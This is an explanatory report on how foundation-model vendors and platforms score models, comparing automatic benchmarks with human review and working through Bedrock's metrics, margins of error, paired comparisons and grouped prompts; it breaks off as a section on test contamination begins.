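# Vendor-reported evaluation of foundation models: automatic benchmarks, human review and the reliability of each

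## What vendors test and the two ways of scoring a model

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that its developer trains on broad data for use in many different tasks. The most widely used are language models, which take in text and produce text; the best known are OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Few customers have a copy of the model they use. They send requests over the internet to a company that runs the model, called the vendor, and pay by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. A model used this way is called a hosted model. The vendor may have developed the model or may only sell access to it. According to OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, customers can get that model directly from OpenAI or through two cloud platforms, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

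The buyer of a hosted model does not see its training data or its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Seeing the weights would not help much, since nobody can tell from billions of numbers whether a model will summarize a lease correctly. The buyer therefore has to judge the model by giving it tasks and checking the results. A company can do this for a handful of models, but Microsoft alone advertises a catalog of more than 11,000, so nearly every buyer starts from tests run by someone else, often the model's seller.

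Most of the published tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, distinguishes the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task the model performs and the metric that scores its answers. In GSM8K, an older benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. A vendor that advertises a GSM8K score as a measure of reasoning is making a claim about the phenomenon based on the model's answers to these word problems.

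### Four kinds of vendor evaluation

The phrase "vendor evaluation" has at least four meanings, which differ in who picks the tasks and who gains from the result.

On the day a model goes on sale, its developer usually publishes a launch table, with benchmarks in the rows and models in the columns. It often also publishes a longer document, the system card, which covers safety tests and known weaknesses. The developer chooses the benchmarks and runs many of the tests itself, sometimes on competitors' models too. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra includes both public benchmarks and ones that exist only inside OpenAI, such as "Internal Data Science Tasks". Many cells for competing models are blank, and the two rows on very long documents have no figure for any other company's model. But OpenAI also reports a higher score for a competitor on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions,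 with 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

In the notes under the table, OpenAI says that each score is the maximum over the model's effort settings, and warns that the versions it tested may give slightly different output from the public version of ChatGPT. These details are part of the test setup, which is everything besides the model that affects a score, including prompts, tools, surrounding software, number of attempts and computing budget. A buyer who runs the same model on a lower effort setting may get a lower score.

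Cloud platforms may also rank the models they sell, as Microsoft does with its leaderboards for Foundry, its model catalog. Microsoft has less reason than a developer to favor one model, but it decides which models to rank and gives priority to "Azure Direct Models", the ones it sells directly. Its headline figure, the quality index, averages scores on eight datasets, so chemistry questions count as much as general knowledge, even for a buyer who wants a model to summarize contracts. Because the datasets are public, outsiders can repeat the test, but the questions can also end up in training data. Microsoft warns that benchmarks become less useful for distinguishing models as developers train on similar material. The general name for this problem is contamination, which means that information about a benchmark's answers reaches the model by a route other than the ability being tested. The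 usual defense is a held-out set, a group of test items that the organizer keeps from the public and from the model's developer.

Platforms also sell tools that let customers run their own evaluations. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers scoring by a program, by people, or by a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's answers, according to its product page *Amazon Bedrock Evaluations*. Microsoft has a tool with built-in benchmark datasets, still in preview. The customer picks the models and can supply the questions, so the vendor has little influence over the outcome beyond the defaults it ships. Of the four kinds of evaluation, only this one can test a model on the buyer's own work, but the buyer has to run it, which the other three don't require.

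Third parties also rank models. Arena, formerly LMArena, began as a research project at UC Berkeley. Visitors to its site compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and Arena turns the votes into a public ranking. Much of its income comes from companies it ranks, although it appears to be the neutral party that the other arrangements lack. *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, the company's press release of January 2026, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with, and gives paid evaluations for labs and other businesses as its source of revenue. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, puts that revenue at an annual rate of more than $100 million. Developers routinely cite their Arena ranks when they launch a model, as The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) points out. When it introduced the paid service,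 LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method "with no preferential treatment" and to keep key datasets public. The payments do not show that the ranking is skewed, but they are a reason to look for evidence of neutrality in the public data and to give the promise itself little weight.

### One question, two answers

Whoever runs the test, a model's answers can be judged in two ways. In automatic evaluation, a program scores the answers and no person reads them. In human review, crowd workers, employees, experts or ordinary users score or compare them.

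In an invented example, two models are asked what an €80 coat costs after a shop cuts its price by 25% and then raises the new price by 25%. The answer key lists 75. Model A correctly replies, "The coat costs €75. A quarter off €80 leaves €60, and a quarter of €60 adds €15." Model B incorrectly replies, "The coat is back at €80, since a cut of 25% and a rise of 25% cancel out."

The most common automatic metric is exact match. Microsoft's leaderboards give a reply a score of one if its text matches the answer in the dataset exactly and zero otherwise. Both models would fail if this rule were applied literally, because neither reply is only "75". Test builders therefore add a step that extracts the answer from the reply, and the score then depends on how that step works.

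| Way of scoring | Model A (right) | Model B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the whole reply | 0 | 0 |
| Exact match on the last number in the reply | 0 (extracts 15) | 0 (extracts 25) |
| Exact match on the first number in the reply | 1 | 0 |
| Reviewer who does the arithmetic | Correct, with a clear explanation | Wrong |
| Reviewer in a hurry | Could lose the comparison | Could win the comparison |

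A test builder can avoid most of this trouble by telling the model to put its final answer in a fixed place. The test then also measures whether the model can follow the format, and a model may give the right answer in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required structured output, and they recommend measuring separately how much the format requirement lowers a model's score.

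Once the extraction works, the program always separates a right answer from a wrong one, however well the wrong one is written. It checks nothing else in the reply. Model A would have received the same score if it had guessed 75 and added a nonsensical explanation. A careful reviewer would notice the nonsense and could also judge whether a customer would understand the reply. But a reviewer who reads two hundred such replies in an afternoon may well accept Model B's wrong answer, because it is short and confident and agrees with a common intuition about percentages.

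If the model is instead asked to write two friendly sentences telling the customer why the coat costs €75 and not €80, there are thousands of good replies, and exact match would give nearly all of them zero. A program could check that the number 75 appears and count the sentences, but a reader has to judge whether the reply is friendly.

### Cost, speed, repeatability and kinds of task

Human review is far more expensive than an automatic benchmark. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to read and compare two answers. A thousand questions then take 50 hours, or 150 if three people read every pair so that the customer can compare their judgments. A program scores the same thousand pairs in seconds. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by European Commission researchers of about 100 studies critical of benchmarks, describes this as a large part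 of the appeal, because developers can run a benchmark repeatedly while they are still building the model. People still have to decide on the questions and the answer key beforehand, and everyone who uses the benchmark inherits their mistakes.

A scoring program is also more repeatable than human review, because it gives the same text the same mark every time. The total can still shift from run to run, since the model may answer the same question differently. Human review adds further variation because two people may mark the same answer differently, and one person may mark it differently on different days. The usual check on this is reviewer agreement, which is how often reviewers give the same item the same verdict.

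The choice between automatic scoring and human review is best made by asking whether someone can write down in advance what a correct answer must contain. The vendors' own division of tasks is a fair first guide. AWS's *Model evaluation on Amazon Bedrock is now Generally Available* (2024) assigns accuracy, robustness and toxicity to automatic scoring, and qualities such as friendliness, style and fit with a company's brand voice to human review. Some tasks don't fit this division. Computer code is open-ended writing, yet a program can score it well by running it against a set of tests, and checking the accuracy of a ten-page report takes an expert reader.

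Benchmark makers mostly choose tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 81.3% used exact match for at least part of the scoring, while 13.0% used human ratings and 17.1% used model judges. Customers ask for plenty of work that has no single right answer, so the low cost of exact match probably explains its wide use better than demand does.

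### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. It is valid if it measures the ability people say it measures. A measurement can be reliable without being valid.

Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics contest that students take without calculators and whose problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose a model solves 27 of 30 such problems this week and 27 of 30 next week. On this evidence, its score of 90% is reliable, and it may be good evidence about contest mathematics. If a vendor offers the score as proof that the model can handle a company's payroll, however, it is not valid for that purpose, because the test contained none of the long, awkward figures found in payroll. Running the test a hundred more times would make the score more reliable but would not support the payroll claim.

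Validity in this sense is a property of how someone uses a score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) expresses this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A. Even the most modest inference, that a model would do about as well on further questions of the same kind, needs three assumptions: that the test questions had no part in building the model, that they are independent draws from a single population of questions, and that there are enough of them for the average to be stable. Wider conclusions, say about "reasoning" or "office work", also require that the tasks cover the ability in question and that other reasonable tests of it give similar results.

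The research group Epoch AI has checked one such wider conclusion against its own work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, published in October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the group's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and applied the standards they expect of people. The two leading models averaged 65%. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard for an employee. These tasks come from one small organization, and the gap between benchmark results and performance at work may be narrower or wider elsewhere. But Hong and colleagues offer general explanations for it, that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train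 a model for the test.

### How the field came to rely on benchmarks

Benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s and became central some thirty years later. The US defense research agency DARPA had funded grand promises about machine translation and vision, with little result. In the late 1980s, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, it began to fund contests on narrow problems, with public training data and scoring on data that the contestants had not seen. The method's great success was ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which a neural network beat all rivals in 2012. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates the deep-learning boom from that result. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes that when researchers retrained the main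 models of that period on a dataset deliberately unlike ImageNet, the models ranked in the same order. Their accuracy figures, however, do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one. The Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to show which model is better, and as a certificate, to certify a level of performance. The historical evidence supports only the first use, but a buyer who wants to know whether a model is good enough needs the second.

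Benchmark rankings have become less dependable with language models. Developers now train on much of the internet, so outsiders cannot tell how well a model's training has prepared it for a given test, and Hardt warns that a worse model may rank higher simply because it had more preparation. One model now handles many tasks, so rankings average over many benchmarks, and adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top. New benchmarks also quickly become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all six models in OpenAI's launch table for Astra score between 92.6% and 96.0%, which leaves little room to tell them apart, yet Microsoft still averages GPQA into its quality index. Human review does not easily solve these problems, because on some tasks the models are now better than the people who would have to grade them.

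## Running an automatic evaluation and working out its margin of error

To run an automatic evaluation on a cloud platform, the customer picks a model, a task and some prompts. The platform sends the prompts to the model, scores the replies and returns a few averages. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft lists a margin of error among the results, so the customer has to calculate one. On the ready-made datasets, it is often larger than the difference between two models' scores.

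### An automatic job on Amazon Bedrock

AWS sells access to its own models and those of other companies on Amazon Bedrock. An automatic evaluation job uses fixed scoring rules, without human reviewers or a model judge. The customer sets one up by choosing a model, a task type, one or more metrics and a dataset, and naming a storage folder for the results, according to AWS's *Starting an automatic model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock*.

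The customer can also change the inference configuration, which includes the maximum length of a reply and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. AWS's sample code sets the temperature to 0.7 and the maximum length to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If a model reasons at length before it answers, this limit can cut it off, and the program then scores an unfinished reply.

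Each job covers one of the four task types listed in AWS's *Model evaluation task types in Amazon Bedrock*: general text generation, summarization, question answering or classification. Bedrock offers accuracy, robustness and toxicity metrics for the first three, but only accuracy and robustness for classification. It calculates accuracy differently for each type, so an accuracy of 0.6 in summarization is not comparable to 0.6 in question answering.

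The customer can upload a file of up to 1,000 prompts, each with a reference answer and an optional category. AWS's example entry pairs the prompt "Bobigny is the capital of" with the reference answer "Seine-Saint-Denis". The customer can instead choose one of nine built-in datasets, all from public collections. AWS's *Use prompt datasets for model evaluation in Amazon Bedrock* states that the company randomly sampled 100 prompts from each. A customer who selects TriviaQA therefore tests a model on about one in a thousand of its questions.

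| Built-in dataset | Year | Public origin | Use in Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | 2003 | News articles and their headlines | Summarization |
| WikiText-2 | 2016 | Wikipedia articles that editors rated good or featured | General text (robustness) |
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts | Question answering |
| T-REx | 2018 | Facts extracted from Wikipedia | General text (accuracy, robustness) |
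| Women's E-Commerce Clothing Reviews | 2018 | 23,000 customer reviews, from the data site Kaggle | Classification |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 16,000 yes/no questions from Google searches | Question answering |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 320,000 questions from Google searches | Question answering |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2020 | 100,000 sentence fragments from the web | General text (toxicity) |
| BOLD | 2021 | 23,679 prompts taken from Wikipedia | General text (toxicity, robustness) |

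All nine have been on the internet for five years or more, so current models may well have met them in training.

An evaluation job that measures only accuracy on a built-in dataset needs 100 replies from the model. Also measuring robustness adds about five altered copies of each prompt, bringing the total to roughly 600 replies. AWS's April 2025 walkthrough, *Going beyond vibes*, says that AWS charges the usual price for the model's input and output text and nothing for the evaluation itself.

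When the job finishes, Bedrock produces a report. For each metric, it gives the dataset, the score, the number of prompts and how many of them received a response, according to AWS's *Review a model model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock*. The report ends with the model and settings used. The full results are in the storage folder, and the customer should open them because the averages can be misleading in ways that reading twenty replies will usually reveal.

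### How Bedrock scores the replies

Amazon has integrated its open-source evaluation library, fmeval, into Bedrock. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Franceschi and colleagues, 2024) describes the library's metrics in more detail than the Bedrock manual does.

For question answering, the accuracy metric is F1 over words, a measure of how far the words of the reply overlap with those of the reference answer. The program first removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". It then calculates precision (P), the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference, and recall (R), the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

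F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris". A model replies, "The capital of France is Paris." Removing the article leaves five words, one of which is in the reference, so precision is 1/5. Recall is 1, because the reply contains the whole reference. F1 is 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2, or 0.33.

| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
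| Paris | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Paris or Lyon | 1/3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | 1/5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Lyon | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The correct sentence scores lower than the reply that names two cities instead of one. A model that answers every question correctly in full sentences could therefore average 0.33, and a buyer might conclude that it gets two questions in three wrong.

AWS's explanations of F1 are unreliable. Its guide to the Bedrock report defines F1 as precision divided by recall. That formula would give 0.2 for the sentence about Paris and could give results above 1, although the guide also states that F1 runs from 0 to 1. AWS's *Using prompt datasets and available evaluation dimensions in model evaluation jobs*, written for SageMaker, gives the correct formula. Schwöbel and colleagues also give the correct formula but make a mistake in their worked example. They score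 the reply "the Antarctic" at 2/3 against the reference "Antarctic", but their own rule removes the article, so the F1 should be 1.

The paper also reproduces part of a report that shows how much the format of a reply can affect its score. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 0.04 on BoolQ by quasi-exact match, which requires the reply to equal the reference once articles and punctuation are removed. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, so random guessing would score about 0.5, and the model must have lost most of its marks for the form of its replies. In a separate comparison of seven models, Schwöbel and colleagues found three with high recall and low scores on the other metrics. Asked whether garlic and onion are in the same family, one of these models replied "False True", which earns full recall because it contains the right answer. The researchers found the problem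 by comparing several metrics and then reading the replies. Bedrock's accuracy figure for question answering is F1 alone, which doesn't allow that comparison.

For general text generation, accuracy is a "real world knowledge" score, which AWS describes only as a measure of how well the model encodes facts. It is probably fmeval's factual-knowledge metric, which uses the same T-REx dataset and gives a reply one point if the expected answer appears anywhere in it, ignoring capitalization. This rule doesn't penalize answers written as full sentences, but it also gives a point to a reply that lists five countries when only one is right.

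Summaries need a more flexible comparison, since two good summaries may share few words. Bedrock uses BERTScore, in which a second, smaller language model turns the words of both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context. The program then matches the words whose lists are most alike, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. In an example from Schwöbel and colleagues, the reference summary is "It is fall." The summary "It is autumn" gets a BERTScore of 0.98, and "It is summer" gets 0.93. The correct summary scores higher, but only by 0.05, so a small difference in BERTScore can reflect a serious error. METEOR, an older metric that relies on lists of synonyms, separates the two summaries much more clearly, at 0.99 and 0.64. The fmeval library includes METEOR, but Bedrock's summarization jobs do not report it.

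Classification has the simplest accuracy score, the share of replies with the right label. The program still has to find the label in each reply. The fmeval library accepts "The answer is 3" when the label is 3, but marks "negative" as wrong when the label for a negative review is 0.

For toxicity, a detector model called Detoxify scores each reply from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more toxic text. Its scores depend on the online comments used to train it, and Schwöbel and colleagues warn that such detectors are unlikely to catch toxicity in every culture and context. The score is of little use when the prompts are ordinary questions; in AWS's walkthrough, all five models scored between 0.0004 and 0.00045. A buyer worried about toxic output needs prompts that tend to provoke it, such as those in RealToxicityPrompts.

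Robustness is how much the output changes when the program alters a prompt without changing its meaning. The program adds typing errors or stray spaces, changes capital letters, or writes numbers as words. For general text, it measures the change by the word error rate, which is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one reply into the other, divided by the reply's length in words. Changing "this is a cat" to "this is a dog" replaces one word in four, a rate of 0.25. A model that varies its wording from run to run will show some change even when the prompt stays the same, so a customer should measure that variation first and compare the two.

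In the other three tasks, robustness is the average change in the accuracy score as a percentage of the original score. The formula in fmeval uses the absolute size of each change, so improvements count against the model. If one of five altered prompts changes the answer from the sentence about Paris (F1 of 0.33) to the single word "Paris" (F1 of 1) and the other four leave it unchanged, the average change is 0.13, or 40% of the original score. A model can also look robust because its original score was zero, as in the Llama 2 report, where the exact-match score on Natural Questions stayed at zero under altered prompts.

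### Microsoft's rankings and Google's evaluation service

With the rankings in Foundry, Microsoft saves the customer the trouble of running anything. The quality index behind them, as Microsoft describes it, averages scores on these datasets:

- BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, for reasoning
- GPQA, ChemBench and FrontierScience, mainly for science
- MMLU-Pro, for general knowledge
- MBPP+, for short programming tasks
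- the telecom part of τ²-bench, for the use of software tools

Microsoft uses 1,000 examples each from BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro. For most datasets, the prompt includes a few worked examples. Microsoft scores answers by exact match, except for code, which must pass a set of tests. These samples are much larger than Bedrock's, and the datasets are harder and mostly newer.

Because every dataset has the same weight in the index, each question counts for more in a smaller dataset. Microsoft lists 198 questions for GPQA Diamond and 2,785 for ChemBench in the tool that lets customers run such benchmarks themselves. If the rankings use the same sets, one GPQA question moves the index about as much as 14 ChemBench questions. Outsiders cannot reconstruct the index exactly, because as of April 2026 Microsoft's description of the calculation still referred to HumanEval and Arena-Hard, which were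 no longer on its list of datasets.

Microsoft acknowledges that its benchmark results may vary with the wording of the prompt and the number of worked examples. For its separate safety rankings, it warns that some benchmarks are poorly documented and that scores may overstate or understate how safe a model is in practice. Microsoft runs only some of the benchmarks itself. Its pages for individual models also include figures from the models' providers where available, and these may come from different test setups. Microsoft does not list chance variation among the limits. It bases its response speed figures on 336 runs over 14 days, but gives neither a number of runs nor a margin of error for its quality figures.

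Google's service is closer to Bedrock's, since the customer supplies the prompts. Google made the current version generally available in July 2026. It has more than 20 ready-made metrics, including exact match and older measures of word overlap, according to Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*. Google Cloud recommends another method, in which a language model writes a list of pass/fail tests for each prompt and applies them to the reply. If the prompt asks for a four-sentence summary of an article in an optimistic tone, the tests might check whether the reply is a summary, has four sentences and is optimistic. A reply that passes two of the three tests scores 66.7%. Unlike exact match, this method can accept a full-sentence answer when the reference answer is only "Paris", but it relies on a model judge.

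### The standard error of a score

A model that answers 80 of 100 prompts correctly would probably not get exactly 80 on another hundred of the same kind. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one such set to the next. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), Anthropic's guide to these calculations, assumes that the prompts are a random sample from a much larger population. Bedrock's built-in datasets fit this assumption well because AWS drew its hundred prompts at random. The population here is the full public dataset, so the margin of error for a TriviaQA score applies to TriviaQA and not to the model's performance on a company's own questions.

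Let p be the share of the population that the model would answer correctly. A randomly chosen prompt scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and the average is p. The variance is the average squared distance from that average. It equals p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). When n prompts are independent of each other, their variances add up, so the total number of correct answers has variance np(1 − p). The score is that total divided by n. Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

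SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true p is unknown, so the observed score takes its place. For 80 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points. With enough prompts, scores from repeated samples follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of the center. The 95% interval is therefore 80% plus or minus 7.8 points, or about 72% to 88%. About 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way contain the true value.

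Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, the number of prompts. The margins below assume a score of 80% on independent prompts.

| Dataset | Prompts | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 in Foundry | 30 | ±14.3 |
| Any built-in dataset in Bedrock | 100 | ±7.8 |
| FrontierScience in Foundry | 160 | ±6.2 |
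| GPQA Diamond in Foundry | 198 | ±5.6 |
| MuSR in Foundry | 756 | ±2.9 |
| Largest dataset a customer can upload to Bedrock | 1,000 | ±2.5 |
| ChemBench in Foundry | 2,785 | ±1.5 |

Microsoft's example result is a TruthfulQA run with 645 of 790 answers correct, a score of 82%. The margin of error is plus or minus 2.7 percentage points.

The formula works badly with few prompts or with scores near 0% or 100%. For 27 correct answers out of 30, it gives an interval from 79% to 101%. The Wilson interval, a correction from 1927, gives 74% to 97% instead. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free software library for evaluations of this kind that includes the Wilson interval.

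Bedrock's F1 and BERTScore averages need a different calculation because a single reply can get a fractional score, such as 0.33 or 0.98. The customer divides the standard deviation of the individual scores (their typical distance from the average) by √n. Miller notes that using the formula for right-or-wrong answers here would make the interval too wide.

AWS's walkthrough shows why the margin of error matters to a buyer. AWS tested five models on questions for an invented nonprofit and ranked them by accuracy. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku came first with 0.503, DeepSeek-R1 second with 0.469, and Amazon's Nova Pro last with 0.388. AWS concluded that Haiku was the most accurate for this dataset, but it did not give the number of prompts. If there were 100, with a standard deviation of 0.3, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.06, and the difference between two averages would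 have a margin of about 0.08. Haiku's 0.115 lead over Nova Pro would exceed that margin, but its 0.034 lead over DeepSeek-R1 could easily be chance.

### Comparing two models

The margin for a difference is larger than the margin for either score, because both scores vary. If the two models answered separate sets of prompts, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances. For two models at about 80% on 100 prompts each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.057, and the 95% margin is about 11 points. Requiring that the two models' 95% intervals not overlap is too strict a test. Each interval extends about 8 points either side of its score, so they stop overlapping only when the gap reaches about 16 points, although a gap of about 11 is enough to show a difference at the 95% level.

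The same calculation applies to published results. In OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, the six models' scores on GPQA Diamond are within 3.4 points of each other. If each score comes from a single run over 198 questions, the margin of error for the difference between the highest and lowest scores is about 4.5 points. A reader cannot tell from the percentages alone whether the highest-scoring model is better than the lowest-scoring one.

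Two models usually answer the same prompts, so the customer can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose Model A gets 80 of 100 right and Model B gets 85.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| A wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The 75 prompts that both models solved and the 10 that neither solved don't show which model is better, so the comparison depends on the other 15. B alone solved ten of these and A alone solved five. If the models were equally good, each of the 15 would be as likely to go to one as to the other, like a fair coin toss. The chance of five or fewer heads in 15 tosses is 4,944/32,768, or 0.151. An equally uneven split in A's favor would have been just as likely, so the customer doubles the figure and gets a p-value of about 0.30. This means that two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven in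 about three comparisons out of ten. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not.

Statisticians call this calculation the exact McNemar test. With 15 disagreements, the better model would have had to win at least 12 for the difference to be significant. A lead of five points on 100 prompts can never reach significance by this test, because even if Model B had solved five prompts that A missed and missed none that A solved, the p-value would be 0.06.

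Miller recommends the paired comparison whenever two models have answered the same questions, because it gives a smaller margin of error without requiring more prompts. The program calculates the difference between the models on each prompt (+1, 0 or −1 in this example) and then the standard error of the average difference. Model B leads Model A by 5 points, plus or minus 7.6. If the two scores had come from separate sets of prompts, the margin would have been 10.5 points, and reducing it to 7.6 would have taken nearly twice as many prompts. Pairing reduces the margin because the same prompts tend to be easy or hard for both models, so part of the chance variation from the choice of prompts affects both scores equally and cancels out.

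A paired comparison needs the individual results for every prompt. Customers who run their own jobs have these in the results files. Vendors' launch tables normally contain only percentages, so outsiders must use the wider, unpaired margin of error.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

A customer who knows what size of difference would matter can work out the number of prompts beforehand. Suppose one model's true accuracy is 80% and the other's is 85%. For the observed gap to count as significant, it must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, chance would push the observed gap below the line half the time. To detect it in 80% of evaluations, a common target, the true gap must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, which makes 2.8 in all. With separate samples of n prompts per model, the requirement is

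0.05 = 2.8 × √((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.15)/n)

and solving for n gives about 900 prompts per model. A gap of ten points, between 80% and 90%, takes only about 200, while a gap of two points takes about 6,000.

When both models answer the same prompts, the number of prompts needed depends on how often exactly one model is right. If that happens on 15% of prompts, as in the example above, about 460 prompts are enough to detect the five-point gap. A trial run of 100 prompts gives a rough estimate of this rate.

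Bedrock's built-in datasets can reveal large differences in score, of about 13 points or more if each model is tested on a separate sample and the weaker one scores 80%. They can show that a cheap model fails at a task or that a change to the settings has broken something, but not which of two good models is better. A customer's own dataset can be large enough for that, since Bedrock accepts up to 1,000 prompts.

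Comparing many models also raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. At a threshold of 0.05, about one comparison in twenty between equally good models will look significant by chance. Nine models make 36 pairs, so if all nine are equally good, nearly two pairs will look significant on average. Chandrahas examined a ranking of nine models that Meta published in 2024 with its Llama 3 models, based on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. He used Holm's procedure, which requires the smallest of the 36 p-values to be below 0.05/36, the next smallest to be below 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant, though each would have been if tested alone.

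Chandrahas had only the overall percentages, so he had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. With the individual answers, he might have found some of the three gaps significant. Even so, differences of about a point were still in doubt on a benchmark 140 times the size of a Bedrock dataset.

### Repeated runs and grouped prompts

So far the only source of chance has been the choice of prompts. The other is the variation in a model's answers from run to run. Miller splits the variance of a score into these two parts:

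variance of the score = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt) / n

Scores vary between prompts because some are harder than others, and within a prompt because the model can answer it differently each time. The standard error calculated from a single run already includes both sources of variance. The customer can reduce the variance within prompts by running each prompt several times and averaging the scores.

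Miller works this out for a test on which the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0% on the hardest prompt to 100% on the easiest. The variance between prompts is then 1/12, and the average variance within a prompt is 1/6. If the same model were run repeatedly on the same 100 prompts, its score would vary with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

| Answers per prompt | Standard error on 100 prompts (points) |
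|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few repetitions. New prompts help more, if they are available. With 400 different prompts answered once each, the standard error would be 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 for 100 prompts answered four times each. Treating the repeated answers as 400 independent results would incorrectly give 2.5 for the second design too.

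Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to make answers more consistent, unless the customer plans to use the model at that setting. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most likely answer. A true/false question it had a 60% chance of answering correctly becomes one it always gets right, and a question with a 40% chance becomes one it always gets wrong. Answers to the same prompt no longer vary, but scores differ more between prompts, and repetition cannot reduce that variance. The average score can also shift with no change in the model, as in one of Miller's examples, where it rises from 67% to 75%.

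The standard formula can understate the margin of error when prompts are grouped. It assumes that every prompt is an independent draw, but many tests ask several questions about the same text. For example, a customer might test a model with five questions about each of 20 contracts. If the model gets either all five right or all five wrong for each contract, the test contains 20 independent results instead of 100. At a score of 80%, the margin is then 17.5 points, more than twice the 7.8 that the standard formula gives.

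Real cases mostly lie somewhere in between. Miller's correction adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group:

SE² (grouped) = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over those pairs, counting each pair in both orders

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on the two questions and s̄ is the average score. If the model tends to get both right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the answers are unrelated, the products cancel out and the standard error stays about the same.

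Miller used results from Anthropic's models to measure how allowing for grouped questions changed the standard error on three public benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only about a tenth. Meta's Llama 3 report was unusual in giving confidence intervals, but Miller thinks those for reading comprehension are probably too narrow because Meta did not allow for grouping.

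Paired comparisons need the same correction, applied to the difference between the two models' scores on each question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models by using a statistical model to estimate a single figure for how much the groups differ in difficulty. If some passages have nearly identical questions and others do not, that figure is only an approximation. Miller's formula does not depend on this figure because it uses the actual scores.

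Google's pass/fail tests raise the same issue. If a model judge applies three tests to each of 100 replies, one per prompt, the customer receives 300 verdicts, but they may not be independent, because a reply based on a misreading of the request may fail all three tests. The safe procedure is to calculate one pass rate per prompt and base the standard error on those 100 rates. If the prompts come in groups, such as several questions about one contract, the customer should also average the rates within each contract and base the standard error on the contract averages.

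## Checking whether a model has seen the test

A margin of error accounts only for chance. If some of the test questions were in the model's training data, the score is too high, and adding more questions of the same kind only narrows the margin of error around the wrong score. The usual defense is to keep the questions private, but this blocks only one of the ways answers reach a model.

### Five routes to the answer

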